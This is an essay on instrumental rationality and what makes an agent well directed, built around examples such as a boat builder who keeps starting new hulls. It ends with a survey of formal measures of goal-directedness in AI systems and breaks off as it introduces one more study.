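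Tenenbaum and Andreou disagree about people who keep switching. In one of Tenenbaum's cases, Larry can't rank being a professional footballer against being a stay-at-home father. He buys a ball and net for $200, changes his mind ten minutes later, and now needs a $200 instructional DVD about fatherhood. Tenenbaum grants that this looks foolish but doesn't count it as irrational, unless Larry changes his mind so often that he ends up with too little money. Andreou thinks Larry has made a mistake even if he can easily afford it, because he could have had the same life and kept his $200.

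The boat builder has wasted months of work instead of $200. By Tenenbaum's standard, she has not been irrational in pursuing her boat as long as she ends up with an acceptable one in an acceptable time. Andreou would fault her even if her second hull had floated, unless the second design was enough better to justify losing the work on the first. Andreou's verdict is more natural if the builder cares how long the boat takes.

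### Intentions that nobody has acted on

A theory that starts from actions may not cover someone who hasn't yet done anything. *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence* (Brunero, 2023) gives the example of a swimmer who intends to race tomorrow and knows that she has to register online. Registration is about to close, and she has had plenty of time to think about it, but she doesn't intend to register. She already seems irrational, although she has taken no steps towards the race.

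Tenenbaum suggested in his book that forming an intention is the limiting case of an early start. On this view, someone who intends to paint a fence is already engaged in a gappy action, with a gap at the beginning. Brunero replies that a gap must belong to an action, and if the swimmer never does anything towards racing, there is no such action, just as there is no hole left once someone has eaten the doughnut. He recommends adding future-directed intentions to the theory as starting points alongside actions.

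Tenenbaum answers that if she has turned down a party because of the race, she has already begun to pursue the goal of racing. If she has done nothing at all, he is somewhat tempted to call her incoherent, but he isn't sure the fault is practical. The fault may lie in her beliefs if intending to race involves believing that one will. He supports this with the example of a climber who intends to reach the top of Everest without believing that he will. The climber thinks he needs very expensive equipment but that he might be wrong, so he buys the cheap kind and hopes it will be enough. This seems coherent to Tenenbaum, though he admits people's intuitions differ.

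The problem affects few long projects, since most people who have one have taken some step toward carrying it out. An exception is Davidson's man who intends to build a squirrel house but never cuts a board. Brunero's addition would cover his case, but it would reintroduce the future-directed intentions that Tenenbaum thinks a theory of rationality doesn't need.

### People who expect to fail later

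Mayr wants to read *War and Peace* during a beach holiday. Whenever he wonders whether to read or swim, Tenenbaum's principle allows him to do either. Many principles leave a choice open. If Mayr has reason to drink coffee but none to prefer a cappuccino to a latte, he may order whichever he likes, but he must order one of them. Tenenbaum's principle doesn't seem to limit what he does at any moment, so he asks how it can guide him.

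Tenenbaum thinks "Do it enough times" is all the guidance an end like this can give. He compares it to a first skydive. The instructor opens the door and gives him time to collect himself, but if he takes too long the plane will turn back. He couldn't use any theory to work out the exact second at which he must bend his legs, yet "jump soon enough" is still guidance. The comparison helps, but someone standing at an open door can hardly forget that time is running out, while a reader on a beach can forget it for a week. Tenenbaum accepts that a long time frame makes things harder, which is why people adopt intermediate policies.

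Mayr has a more specific worry about people who know their own weaknesses. He describes himself as an inveterate procrastinator with novels, and he will be just as tempted to swim tomorrow. If he postpones the book, he may still finish it, perhaps because he breaks a leg and can't swim, but he would be taking too great a risk. He suspects that the theory needs an extra principle against relying too heavily on one's later self.

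Tenenbaum thinks the existing principle is enough. If I expect to fail unless I adopt a stricter policy, then I am not taking sufficient means until I adopt it. He is uneasy about this answer, though, because it requires me to predict my own future conduct as I would predict rain. If I give up skydiving because I predict that I will be too cowardly to jump, I seem to be excusing myself from something that is up to me. But if I ignore my limitations, I fail to face reality. He leaves open how people should balance these considerations.

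Uncertainty about success raises a further problem, since few people who start a novel know that they can write a good one. On Tenenbaum's theory, someone who doesn't know that she can do a thing can only be *trying* to do it, which he regards as a different action. Paul (2023), in *Rational powers and inaction*, objects that this sets the wrong standard. Staying out all night is arguably compatible with trying to run a marathon the next day, but a rational runner stays at home because she wants to finish. Tenenbaum replies that anyone who is really trying prefers the means that are more likely to succeed. He can therefore criticise the runner who stays out, provided that staying out serves no other end of hers.

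Paul also suggests that people may do best with rules stricter than their ends require. Those who allow themselves an occasional lapse often end up lapsing frequently, so treating every lapse as a fault may be the best way to keep lapses rare. A novelist who feels guilty about each missed day may write on 60 days, while one who understands that no single day matters may write on only 20. This suggests that bearing the nonsupervenience thesis in mind could be bad for one's work, though it doesn't refute the thesis.

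Mayr's remaining objection concerns hindsight. In one of Tenenbaum's examples, an author spends the early part of his project watching too much football. He sees that he will never finish at this rate, adopts some intermediate policies and writes a decent book. Tenenbaum holds that, as far as the book is concerned, he was rational the whole time, because he wrote a good book through his own competent efforts and it wasn't late. Mayr finds it more natural to say that he was irrational at first and then corrected himself. While he was watching football, he couldn't know that he would later find a policy that worked, so he couldn't know whether he was complying with the principle meant to guide him.

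Tenenbaum answers that the author had a reason to change course because he could see where the pattern was leading, not because he had already been irrational. This explains how he could correct himself, but whether he was irrational in his first weeks still depends on what he did in later ones.

The same is true of the boat builder. If she finishes the third hull soon enough, Tenenbaum has to say she was rational about her boat for the whole two years. If she never finishes one, she was irrational over that time, though perhaps not on any day of it. A visitor to the shed can't yet know which is true, but he can see three hulls and predict a fourth. On Tenenbaum's own principle, that is reason enough for her to adopt a policy of not looking at new drawings until the third hull floats.

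## Success as the test of a well-directed agent

Tenenbaum's verdict on the boat builder depends partly on whether she ever finishes a boat. We could go further and adopt an *achievement criterion*, judging agents purely by their results. A visitor could apply it by counting boats, without asking how the builder plans or what she knows. It also applies to agents whose minds are nothing like hers. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, imagines a being called Al who knows everything, can do anything and is perfectly rational. Al never has to deliberate, because Al sees at a glance what to do. Al would pass any test of success, but would seem to lack good direction if that consisted in thinking things through and settling on a plan.

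Achievement criteria can be more or less demanding. In order of increasing strength, a well-directed agent might be one that

1. reaches the ends it has;
2. reaches them, and would also have reached them in a range of other circumstances;
3. does all this, and also meets the wider standards that apply to it, such as those that come from its needs.

Each criterion includes the one before, so if a well-directed agent can fail the first, it can fail all three. But an agent that passes the first by luck may still fail the second or third.

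### Good luck and bad luck

Adam Morton, in *Accomplishment*, describes three people who each bake a perfect pound cake. Alice pours random quantities from packets without reading the labels, and opens the oven when she thinks the cake might be ready. Bruce follows a good recipe and sets the oven to 325 degrees, not realising that its dial is in centigrade. That would burn the cake, but a wiring fault holds the temperature at 160. Charles makes no such mistake, but his cake turns out well only because his way of mixing the batter happens to make up for the low air pressure that day. The same method would have failed in normal weather at sea level.

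All three reached their end, so the first criterion is too weak. Adam Morton compares them to people whose beliefs are true by luck. Such people lack knowledge, and the bakers' successes are not *accomplishments*. Ernest Sosa, whom he quotes, similarly says that someone who flips a switch to turn on a light falls short if the light comes on through the wrong sort of luck rather than his competence. We could therefore require that the agent reach its ends through competence. This would exclude Alice and the builder who finished a boat only because his timber merchant ran out of wood for his other designs.

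It is hard to say how much luck competence allows. Suppose a fugitive jumps into the only car available. One in ten cars of that kind won't start, but this one does. We would say his plan worked. Now suppose he pays off his mortgage by buying 90,000 of the 100,000 tickets in a lottery and winning. His chance of success was again 90 per cent, but we would say he was lucky. Adam Morton thinks we are more forgiving when the risk comes from a fact the agent doesn't know, such as the state of the car, than when it comes from a random draw. He admits that this distinction may not hold up under close examination.

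Requiring competence also doesn't help capable people who have bad luck. The builder who lost his only hull in a fire just before the launch was well directed, but he didn't reach his end, so he fails the first criterion and therefore the other two. Adam Morton gives the example of Hannibal, who hid his troops below a ridge at Trasimene to ambush a Roman army. Suppose there was a one in ten chance that Roman scouts would spot them. The scouts didn't, and the ambush succeeded. If a scout had happened to look in the other direction, the same careful plan would have failed.

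Tenenbaum (2023), in his replies to critics, prefers not to count people who act on false beliefs as successfully exercising their rational powers. The builder who lost his hull falsely believed it was safe in his shed. But Tenenbaum adds that not much depends on this choice, since he could restate his principles in terms of what the agent believes. On the restated version, the builder was rational throughout. That seems the better result, because he had no way of knowing about the fire.

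### Two cowards

Tenenbaum also describes a more troubling way to meet the first criterion. Sticker and Shifter each set off to bring the Holy Grail back to their country. On the way, they learn that a frightening rabbit threatens to devour anyone who goes further. Both are cowards. Sticker keeps his end but never gets any closer to the Grail. He spends the rest of his life taking a few steps towards the rabbit, losing his nerve and going back to his hiding place. Shifter says to herself, "Well, who needs this trinket?" and goes home.

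Sticker fails the first criterion and breaks Tenenbaum's principle about taking sufficient means, but Shifter does neither. She stopped advancing towards the Grail and stopped pursuing it at the same moment, so she never had the end while neglecting the means. The first criterion concerns only whether she reaches the ends she has, and the Grail is no longer one of them. If she drops every end as soon as it proves dangerous, she will never fail through cowardice to reach an end she still has.

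Shifter's record isn't due to luck, so requiring competence doesn't help. Considering other circumstances doesn't help either, because she would also have gone home if she had met a dragon on the path or a steep cliff.

Tenenbaum thinks Shifter still falls short of ideal rationality, because instrumental rationality is a general capacity to pursue whatever ends one has. Physics sets some limits on this capacity, since nobody can pursue an end that requires travelling faster than light. But Shifter could walk past the rabbit, and only her cowardice leads her to expect that she won't. Tenenbaum calls such a limit internal to the will, and so counts cowardice as an instrumental vice.

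Turning back from a deadly animal may be sensible, and a prudent traveller might have gone home on the same day as Shifter. But on other occasions the traveller would face a small danger for something she greatly wanted, while Shifter gives up whatever she is pursuing as soon as she would have to face any danger. We therefore can't tell them apart by watching one trip.

Another objection is that courage has nothing to do with getting what one wants. On an Aristotelian view, people show courage only in pursuing good ends, so a daring burglar isn't brave. Tenenbaum assumes the opposite view, which he calls Kantian, without arguing for it. But his point holds whether or not we call the burglar's daring "courage", because a burglar who runs from every barking dog is worse at pursuing his ends than one who doesn't.

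The boat builder is like Shifter in how she treats her designs, since she never fails at a design she is still trying to build. She is closer to Sticker when it comes to the boat, an end she has kept for two years while repeatedly taking a few steps towards it and then starting over. By the first criterion, she does well or badly depending on whether we count the designs or the boat among her ends.

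### Falling into gaps

The second criterion requires reliability. Shepherd discusses reliability in answering a different question, what makes something an agent at all. Davidson, and later Christian List and Philip Pettit, answered that an agent must meet at least some basic standards of rationality. Shepherd wants a broader notion, because few philosophers would call a single-celled organism rational, yet we can say that its behaviour succeeds or fails. He identifies three elements that many agents share:

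- *Imputable standards.* We can attribute goals to the system on the basis of its needs or functions. For example, a biologist may treat avoiding obstacles as a goal if avoiding them helps the organism to survive or reproduce.
- *Coherence.* The system's behaviour makes sense in the light of those standards and of its surroundings.
- *Reliability.* The system meets the standards, or comes close enough, with some regularity.

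A paramecium, a single cell that swims by beating tiny hairs, has all three to some degree. When it meets an obstacle or certain substances, it backs away and sets off again in a slightly different, random direction. This is inefficient, but it works well enough for many paramecia to live long enough to reproduce. Tyler Burge thinks such organisms are already primitive agents. Others will doubt this, because a paramecium also reproduces by splitting in two, which is no less complicated or important than how it swims but seems to be just part of the mechanics of life. Shepherd doesn't decide the matter, but he thinks the paramecium is at least on the way to being an agent.

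Shepherd contrasts it with an imaginary system that can move in only one direction along a surface. To survive, the system needs to find a small gap and fall in. It moves blindly forward and once in a long while comes across a gap. Shepherd says this may be enough for the system, but that its success doesn't bring it any closer to being an agent.

When gaps are rare, the system is unreliable, but it also lacks coherence, because the position of the gaps makes no difference to where it goes. On a surface with a gap every few inches, it would succeed almost every time. It would still lack coherence, because it would be moving exactly as it did before.

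Shepherd makes the same point with an example from Sean Foran, in which an animal sees a predator and immediately drops to the ground. Seeing the predator causes the movement but doesn't shape it, since the animal would drop in the same way wherever the predator was. A system whose movements were shaped by the gaps would turn towards them.

The second criterion is therefore too weak if it counts only easy circumstances. If we include surfaces where the gaps lie off to one side, the blind system fails, as it should. But a range wide enough to exclude every lucky system may also exclude real agents. Shepherd describes two chimpanzee experiments, which he takes from Susan Hurley. In the first, a chimpanzee learns to find food by choosing whichever box another chimpanzee indicates. When the boxes change places without the other animal's knowledge, the learner keeps choosing the indicated box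 and gets no food. In the second, subordinate chimpanzees compete for food with dominant ones. The subordinates notice whether a dominant animal has seen the food, and they tend to take the food only when the dominant animal hasn't seen it.

Chimpanzees thus seem to respond to what others have seen when competing with them, but not when relying on their help. Hurley describes such animals as having "islands of practical rationality". Decades of research on reasoning have found circumstances in which people, too, are systematically bad at getting what they want. If agents had to be reliable in every circumstance to be well directed, nobody would be well directed.

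This may be why it is wise not to define agency by the three elements. Shepherd declines to treat them as necessary conditions because doing so would take a lot of work, he is unsure that it would succeed, and he doesn't need to. Reliability clearly illustrates the problem. A castaway who lights a signal fire every night for years may never attract a ship, but he is certainly an agent, and he may be directing his efforts as well as anyone could.

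### The digger wasp and the wider standards

*Sphex*, a digger wasp, drags a paralysed cricket to the burrow where she will lay her eggs. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. According to a well-known description, if someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again, apparently every time. Shepherd notes that the wasp's real behaviour may be more complicated, so it is safer to treat the wasp in the story as hypothetical.

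This hypothetical wasp checks her burrow properly every time, but if the interference continues, she will never get the cricket inside. Shepherd therefore distinguishes success by the standard of a particular plan or goal from success by the standards that apply to the system more broadly. Any fairly complex system has a range of needs, functions or intentions, and no one plan covers them all. A system that can't adjust its routines may carry out each of them perfectly and still not get what it needs.

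The boat builder might plan one morning to cut a frame for her third hull. If the frame matches the drawing, she has succeeded by that plan's standard. But she also intends to have a boat and sail it along the coast, and by the standards of those intentions her two years have been a failure. A neighbour who wanted to keep her ashore could leave an attractive new drawing on her bench every few months, and she would start again each time, like the wasp with her cricket. Unlike the wasp, who can't change her routine, the builder fails because she changes her plans too easily. Shepherd mostly emphasises the drawbacks of inflexibility, but an agent can also fall short of its wider standards by being too flexible.

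The third criterion therefore explains what is wrong with the builder even on days when her work is faultless. But it is still too weak. A rich man would meet it if his staff foresaw everything he would want or need and quietly arranged it in advance, whatever the circumstances. He would reliably reach his ends, and be healthy, safe and well fed, without ever giving an order or doing anything to organise his own conduct.

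The criterion can also be too strong, depending on where the wider standards come from. A biologist might say that human beings need to reproduce. A woman who decides not to have children doesn't meet that standard, but this isn't a sign that she directs her life badly. Someone who goes on hunger strike for a political cause knowingly damages her health, but she isn't necessarily badly directed either.

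We could count only the wider standards set by the agent's own ends, but people can change their ends. Tenenbaum imagines someone devoted to singing who takes up marathon running and finds that she can't sing well while out of breath. She can't sing as much as possible and also be as good a runner as possible, so she has to revise at least one of these ends. She might decide to sing a lot and be a decent runner, which would let her meet her own standards and seems perfectly reasonable. But Shifter also meets her own standards by lowering them. An agent can therefore escape standards that come from her own ends by giving up, but using standards from outside the agent would condemn people who are well directed.

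### Allowing for circumstances

The builder whose hull burnt would have launched it in nearly all the circumstances he could reasonably have expected. We could repair the second criterion to handle his case by asking only how often the agent would succeed over a suitable range of circumstances, as the success-rate view does for ability, instead of requiring actual success.

The verdict now depends on which range of circumstances is suitable. If Charles lives high in the mountains and never bakes anywhere else, his method will give him good cakes for the rest of his life. It is unreliable only if we count kitchens at sea level. Shepherd suggests that we might describe the agency of gods or angels in terms of all possible circumstances, but that human beings, like other animals, belong to a smaller set of circumstances. The norms that apply to an agent depend on how it is made and where it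 lives.

For support, he cites the philosopher Jennifer Morton, who studies how poverty affects practical reasoning. A cleaner might intend for eight years to train as a nurse, but every month, after she pays the rent, keeps the car running and feeds her children, she has nothing left for the course. By the first criterion, such a cleaner has failed at one of her main ends, but she may be using her money better than most people with larger incomes use theirs.

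In *Do the Standards of Rationality Depend on Resource Context?*, Sampson (2022) criticises Jennifer Morton's view that an agent should reason by the norms that let her reliably achieve her ends, given her cognitive capacities, in the contexts she regularly faces. When resources are very scarce, these norms favour short-term ends, so on Morton's view the cleaner reasons as she should.

Jennifer Morton applies the same view to a harder case. Herb borrows money at very high interest rates month after month. He knows that he could get out of debt if he claimed a tax credit, gave up lattes and moved his car in time to avoid parking tickets, and he would rather be out of debt than live as he does. Morton denies that he is irrational, because the short-term reasoning that leads him to buy the latte usually serves him well.

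Her evidence comes from psychology. In a study in India, 464 sugar-cane farmers did worse on tests of problem-solving and cognitive control before the harvest, when their incomes were low, than after it, when their incomes were high. In an experiment, people played a video game in which they launched blueberries at targets. Players with fewer shots used each one more efficiently from the start. But when the rules let them borrow shots from later rounds, they borrowed more than players with plenty of shots, often in ways that hurt their overall result.

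These findings are not entirely secure. *Scarcity*, a page of course notes, reports that researchers repeated 20 studies of this kind in 2021 and got significant results in only four. Another team repeated all the experiments in one of its own earlier papers, and most held up, though the first experiment did not. Jennifer Morton's argument about norms could hold even if scarcity had no effect on test scores, because it may still be best for a poor person to deal with this month's rent first.

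Sampson offers other explanations of the same behaviour. Perhaps scarcity makes people irrational by taking up so much of their attention. Saying so need not mean blaming them, since anyone would reason worse under such pressure. Or their ends may have changed. A player who sees that he doesn't have enough shots to win the game may sensibly decide to do his best in the current round.

Sampson's main argument against the verdict on Herb is that Herb could have reasoned differently. Jennifer Morton thinks that people can't easily switch from their usual way of reasoning to a long-term one when they need to. Sampson replies that poor people do this all the time, since most of them don't deal in drugs, shoplift or take highly addictive drugs, although these things often have short-term benefits. This is weaker evidence than he suggests. A person may refrain from shoplifting because she thinks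 it wrong, or because it has never occurred to her, without reasoning about the long term. But Herb already knows what he would have to do to get out of debt, so it is hard to believe that his way of reasoning prevents him from seeing it.

Tenenbaum distinguishes between internal and external limits. In judging whether an agent is well directed, we should allow for external limits, which are outside her will, such as a fire or a low wage. If we also allowed for internal limits, Shifter would count as well directed relative to her cowardice, and nobody would ever be badly directed. The cleaner's difficulty is external. Jennifer Morton and Sampson disagree about Herb because they disagree about whether he could set aside his habit of short-term reasoning.

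The boat builder has no such excuse. She would finish a boat if nobody ever sent her new drawings, but boat builders ordinarily receive them, and how she responds to them is up to her.

Allowing for circumstances in this way gives the right verdict on the unlucky builder and the cleaner, but it also means that an agent can be well directed without ever succeeding. Jennifer Morton argues in *Trapped in the Present* that being poor is essentially being in a context that systematically undermines a reasonable agent's future-directed agency. If she is right, many people's achievements may be better evidence of their situation than of how well they direct themselves.

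### Counting the ends that agents drop

Shifter passes the repaired criterion as easily as the original, because she still avoids failing at any end she has kept. A different repair is to count the outcome of every end an agent adopts, including those it later abandons. Suppose Sticker and Shifter each adopt ten ends over the years. Six turn out to be frightening, and both travellers reach the other four. A third traveller adopts only four ends, all safe, and reaches them all.

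| | Adopted | Dropped | Reached | Share of adopted ends kept | Share of kept ends reached | Share of adopted ends reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker | 10 | 0 | 4 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Shifter | 10 | 6 | 4 | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Third traveller | 4 | 0 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sticker gets a perfect score if we count only how many ends an agent keeps, and Shifter does if we count how many of those the agent reaches. If we divide the ends reached by all the ends adopted, both cowards score badly, as they should, but the third traveller scores best. His record would be the same whether or not he had a fault. He may want nothing that lies beyond the safe roads, in which case he has no instrumental fault, since Tenenbaum's theory sets no requirements on what people want. Or he may avoid dangerous ends because he knows that he would drop them, in which case he has Shifter's fault,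 but it takes effect earlier.

Counting dropped ends also penalises people who drop them for good reasons. At the height of the pandemic, Tenenbaum started arranging a trip to Rio de Janeiro and then realised that he didn't know whether he could get there and back on the dates he had free. He could give up the idea or aim only at *trying* to go, and he thinks that instrumental rationality required neither. If he had given it up, a count would have treated him just like Shifter. To tell them apart, we have to know why each of them gave up, which a count of successes and failures doesn't record.

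Good reasons for giving up are hard to specify, because people often quit when they stop believing that they can succeed. In *Grit*, Morton and Paul argue that perseverance therefore requires some resilience of belief. A gritty person goes on expecting that her efforts may pay off, despite setbacks that suggest otherwise. They think this can be rational up to a point, depending partly on whether she faces severe scarcity or oppression. *Rationality Only for the Rich?* presents a dilemma in which some of the beliefs that give a poor person her best chance of escaping poverty may count as irrational, so she may have to choose between being rational and succeeding. If success were the test of good direction, she should keep those beliefs, however little evidence she had for them.

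*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that it is unclear how a gritty person's thinking before she commits to a goal fits with her thinking afterwards. For example, if setbacks should count for less once she has committed, it might be rational for her to continue a project that would have been irrational to start on the same evidence. The builder would have benefited from more of this resilience with her first hull. But she abandoned it for some reason other than a loss of confidence in finishing, so what she lacks is not quite grit.

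Adam Morton has a pair of examples that comes closer to her problem. Two people do well in job interviews. One hasn't prepared and gets through by intense concentration. The other has found out what each panel member cares about and has practised answering questions on those topics. Both accomplished a good interview, but only the second also accomplished *being able* to give one. Similarly, a boat builder who finishes because she asked her friends not to send her tempting drawings has done more to direct herself than one who finishes because none happened to arrive that year.

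Our builder made no such arrangements. If she would abandon any long project for a more attractive version of it, she has an internal limit on her power to pursue ends, as Shifter does, although nothing frightens her. If she does this only with boats, she may direct the rest of her life perfectly well. We can't tell which is true from three hulls, but we might be able to from her record with other long projects.

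## Formal measures of goal-directedness

Researchers who study artificial agents want to know whether a system is pursuing a goal, but it is easier to observe whether the system reaches one. They can run the same system thousands of times and sometimes look inside it. Several researchers have tried to define goal-directedness precisely enough to compute it, and they disagree about whether success should be part of the definition.

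### Losing while trying to win

Shimi (2020), in *Focus*, points out that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, would consistently lose to AlphaZero, a stronger program, but would be no less directed at winning in those games. So it can make sense to describe AlphaGo as trying to win even when the description doesn't let us predict that it will win. Shimi allows that some minimum of competence may be necessary, because if someone plays badly enough, we may doubt that he is trying to win.

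Shimi therefore proposes to measure *focus* separately from competence. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation, and we can find out how focused a policy is on a goal as follows:

1. Treat the goal as a set of states of the world. Give a reward of 1 for being in any of those states and 0 for being in any other.
2. Collect the policies that reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, would produce from these rewards. Include the mediocre policies from early in training.
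3. Measure how far the policy is from this collection, for example by the proportion of situations in which it chooses a different action.

Focus increases as the distance decreases. AlphaGo can score highly on focus even when it loses, because the collection includes both weak and strong players.

The collection is hard to define. If it includes untrained policies, it includes every policy, so every policy is perfectly focused on every goal. Shimi first suggested requiring enough training to update the program's estimate for every state, but dropped this after a commenter objected that a program that had visited every state in Go would already be extremely capable.

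Some goals are also so easy to reach that focusing on them means little. Every policy reaches the goal of being in some state, so Shimi would give less weight to focus on very broad goals. In another of the commenter's examples, a system that fetches bananas shouldn't count as fully focused on the goal "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess", though everything it does serves that goal. The commenter suggests testing the system in many environments, including one with no bananas and a chessboard on which it could win in one move.

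The boat builder's case raises a further difficulty. On nearly every working day, she does what someone trained to finish a boat would do. If she worked 500 days in two years and did otherwise only on the two days when she changed designs, 99.6 per cent of her choices would match that person's. By this count, she is almost perfectly focused on finishing a boat, even though she may never finish one.

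### Agents with a bounded failure rate

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make success part of their definition. They want to find out what an agent must have learned if it can reach many different goals, not to describe everything that being directed towards a goal involves.

Their goals are sequences of sub-goals, or choices between such sequences. For example, someone might tell a maintenance robot either to repair a machine, which takes several steps in a fixed order, or to find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent with policy π is a *bounded goal-conditioned agent* if, for every goal ψ whose depth is at most *n*,

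P(π reaches ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest probability with which any policy reaches ψ).

Here δ is a maximum failure rate between 0 and 1, measured against the best possible policy. If the best policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, the robot must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

This is a demanding version of the criterion that a well-directed agent reaches its ends reliably. It allows for difficult tasks, because no agent has to do better than the best possible policy, and for one-off bad luck, because it concerns probabilities rather than single outcomes. But it doesn't allow for limited skill. Suppose a perfect Go player would beat AlphaZero in nearly every game and AlphaGo would win one game in a hundred. AlphaGo then meets the definition for the goal of beating AlphaZero only if δ is about 0.99, which requires almost nothing of an agent.

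Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows such an agent's policy can work out how its environment behaves. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and let P̂ be the estimate of P that we can derive from the policy alone. Then

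|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The left-hand side is the error in the estimate. Suppose P is 0.5, δ is 0.5 and *n* is 101. The right-hand side is √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1, so the estimate must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If *n* were 11, the error could be as large as 0.32. If δ is 0.9, *n* must be 501 to bring the limit on the error back to 0.1. So an agent that succeeds at long enough goals even a tenth as often as the best possible policy must have learned a great deal about its environment.

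The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can steam any number of planks, and steaming makes each plank pliable with probability 0.7. We give it a choice between two goals. It can press the left button and then steam 50 planks of which at most *k* become pliable, or press the right button and then steam 50 of which more than *k* do. The right button is much the better bet when *k* is 10, and the left button is when *k* is 45. As *k* increases, a perfect agent switches from right to left when *k* reaches 35. We can observe that switch and divide 35 by 50 to get 0.7, without seeing any planks steamed. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so the estimate has a margin of error.

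### Good at every step

The result is different for *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals they must reach immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's policy puts no limits on what any of these probabilities might be.

A myopic agent needs to know only which action is best. If the robot wants its next plank to be pliable, it is enough to know that steaming works more often than soaking. Steaming might work 70 per cent of the time and soaking 60 per cent, or the rates might be 7 and 6 per cent. The robot would steam the plank in either case, so we can't tell from its choice which is true.

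A long task often requires more than such a ranking. To decide whether to attempt a long repair or fetch an engineer, the robot has to compare its chance of completing every stage of the repair with its chance of finding an engineer. It may know the best next move in each course of action without knowing which course to take. This problem is separate from the compounding of small errors, because it would arise even if the robot always made the best possible next move.

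The boat builder has a different problem, because she knows how wood behaves and how long a hull takes. The theorem implies that an agent that is good at long tasks must have learned about its environment, but it doesn't imply the converse. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with an accurate model of the world might still fail because it plans badly. They also don't claim that a successful agent uses its model to plan, or that it knows what the model contains in any richer sense.

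Their agents are also given goals from outside and can't replace them. An agent that gave up whenever things became frightening, as Shifter did, would count as failing. And because the allowed time limits include "eventually", an agent whose goal is to have a boat eventually could take forty years to get one.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the method still worked reasonably well. With goals of depth up to 50, its average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Because these agents had been built to learn a model and plan with it, the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing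 model, while the claim that every capable agent has one depends on the proof.

### Prediction, consistency and capability

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues measure goal-directedness by predictive accuracy instead of success. A mouse is directed towards cheese to the extent that we can predict its movements by supposing that it is trying to get cheese. To allow for mice that are bad at this, they consider every level of success a mouse could have and, for each level, take the most random policy that achieves it. The mouse's score depends on how well the policy that fits best predicts what it does.

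Suppose a mouse comes to a junction with cheese on the left. If it always turns left, we can predict its behaviour perfectly, which is a gain of one bit of information over guessing. If it turns left four times in five, the gain is about 0.28 bits, and if it turns left half the time, the gain is zero. A mouse that always turns right also scores one bit, because the hypothesis that it gets the cheese as rarely as possible predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that one might prefer to give such a mouse a negative score. As it stands, their measure captures how closely the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese, so a mouse that never gets any can still score highly.

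Both of these proposals start from a particular goal. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), John Wentworth instead asks whether a policy is consistent with *any* set of values. The danger is that the answer may always be yes, because however erratically someone behaves, we can invent values that make each of her actions the best one at that moment.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), which cites Wentworth's essay, proposes a measure meant to exclude such convoluted values. A policy's score is how much more likely it is to come from a set of policies that are optimal for randomly chosen rewards than from a set chosen entirely at random. If a trained classifier gives an 80 per cent probability that the policy comes from the first set, the score is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In a stricter version, only a few states carry any reward, so scoring well requires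 planning several steps ahead. In tests on small artificial environments, high-scoring policies tended to keep more states within reach and were less likely to get stuck repeating an action that changed nothing.

This still gives the wrong result for the boat builder. Her conduct is close to optimal for someone who gets a reward only when she takes up an attractive new drawing, and these rewards are simple and rare. She can therefore pass a test of consistency by being well directed towards something, even though she lacks direction towards the boat she says she wants.

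In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) define a model's goal-directedness as its propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a goal it has been given. To measure this, they first test the model on subtasks to find out what it can do. They then work out how well it would do on the whole task if it made full use of those capabilities, and compare this with how well it actually does.

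Suppose a model can do each of ten steps 90 per cent of the time. If it uses its abilities fully, it should complete all ten about 35 per cent of the time. A model that does so is fully directed towards the goal, even though it usually fails. If it succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, it is not using all of its ability. By the same standard, AlphaGo can lose every game to AlphaZero without being any less directed at winning. Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on tasks that required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out plans, and found that most were not fully goal-directed.

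This measure comes closest to explaining what is wrong with the builder. She passes every test of carpentry and has the skills to build a boat in two years, but she has no boat. The measure also detects Shifter's problem, because the testers choose the goal and she can't improve her score by dropping it.

But the result depends on which abilities the testers count. Suppose they add a subtask of sticking to one design for a year while new drawings keep arriving, and the builder fails it. If they then recalculate how well someone with her abilities would do, they will expect her to finish nothing, and her score will be perfect. To avoid this, they have to treat sticking to a design as part of goal-directedness rather than as a capability. Everitt and colleagues' definition doesn't determine where to draw this line, which is the same line that Tenenbaum draws between external limits and limits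 internal to the will.

One could instead test directly whether an agent keeps its goals. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI agents, describes such a test by Chiappetta and Mahari. It examines whether a system keeps its goal despite ambiguity and attempts to redirect it, and whether its actions remain consistent across turns of a conversation. At level 0, a system only reacts to what happens. At level 1, it can restate its goal but is easily redirected, and at level 2, it keeps its goal within a single context or for a short time. The builder can restate her goal to any visitor and keeps to a design for months, but a good drawing redirects her.

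### A language model finding its way

An agent may also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. Davidson's man who starts a war to end all wars acts sensibly given what he believes. To judge an artificial agent by this standard, we would need to know what it believes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to determine this for language model agents in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

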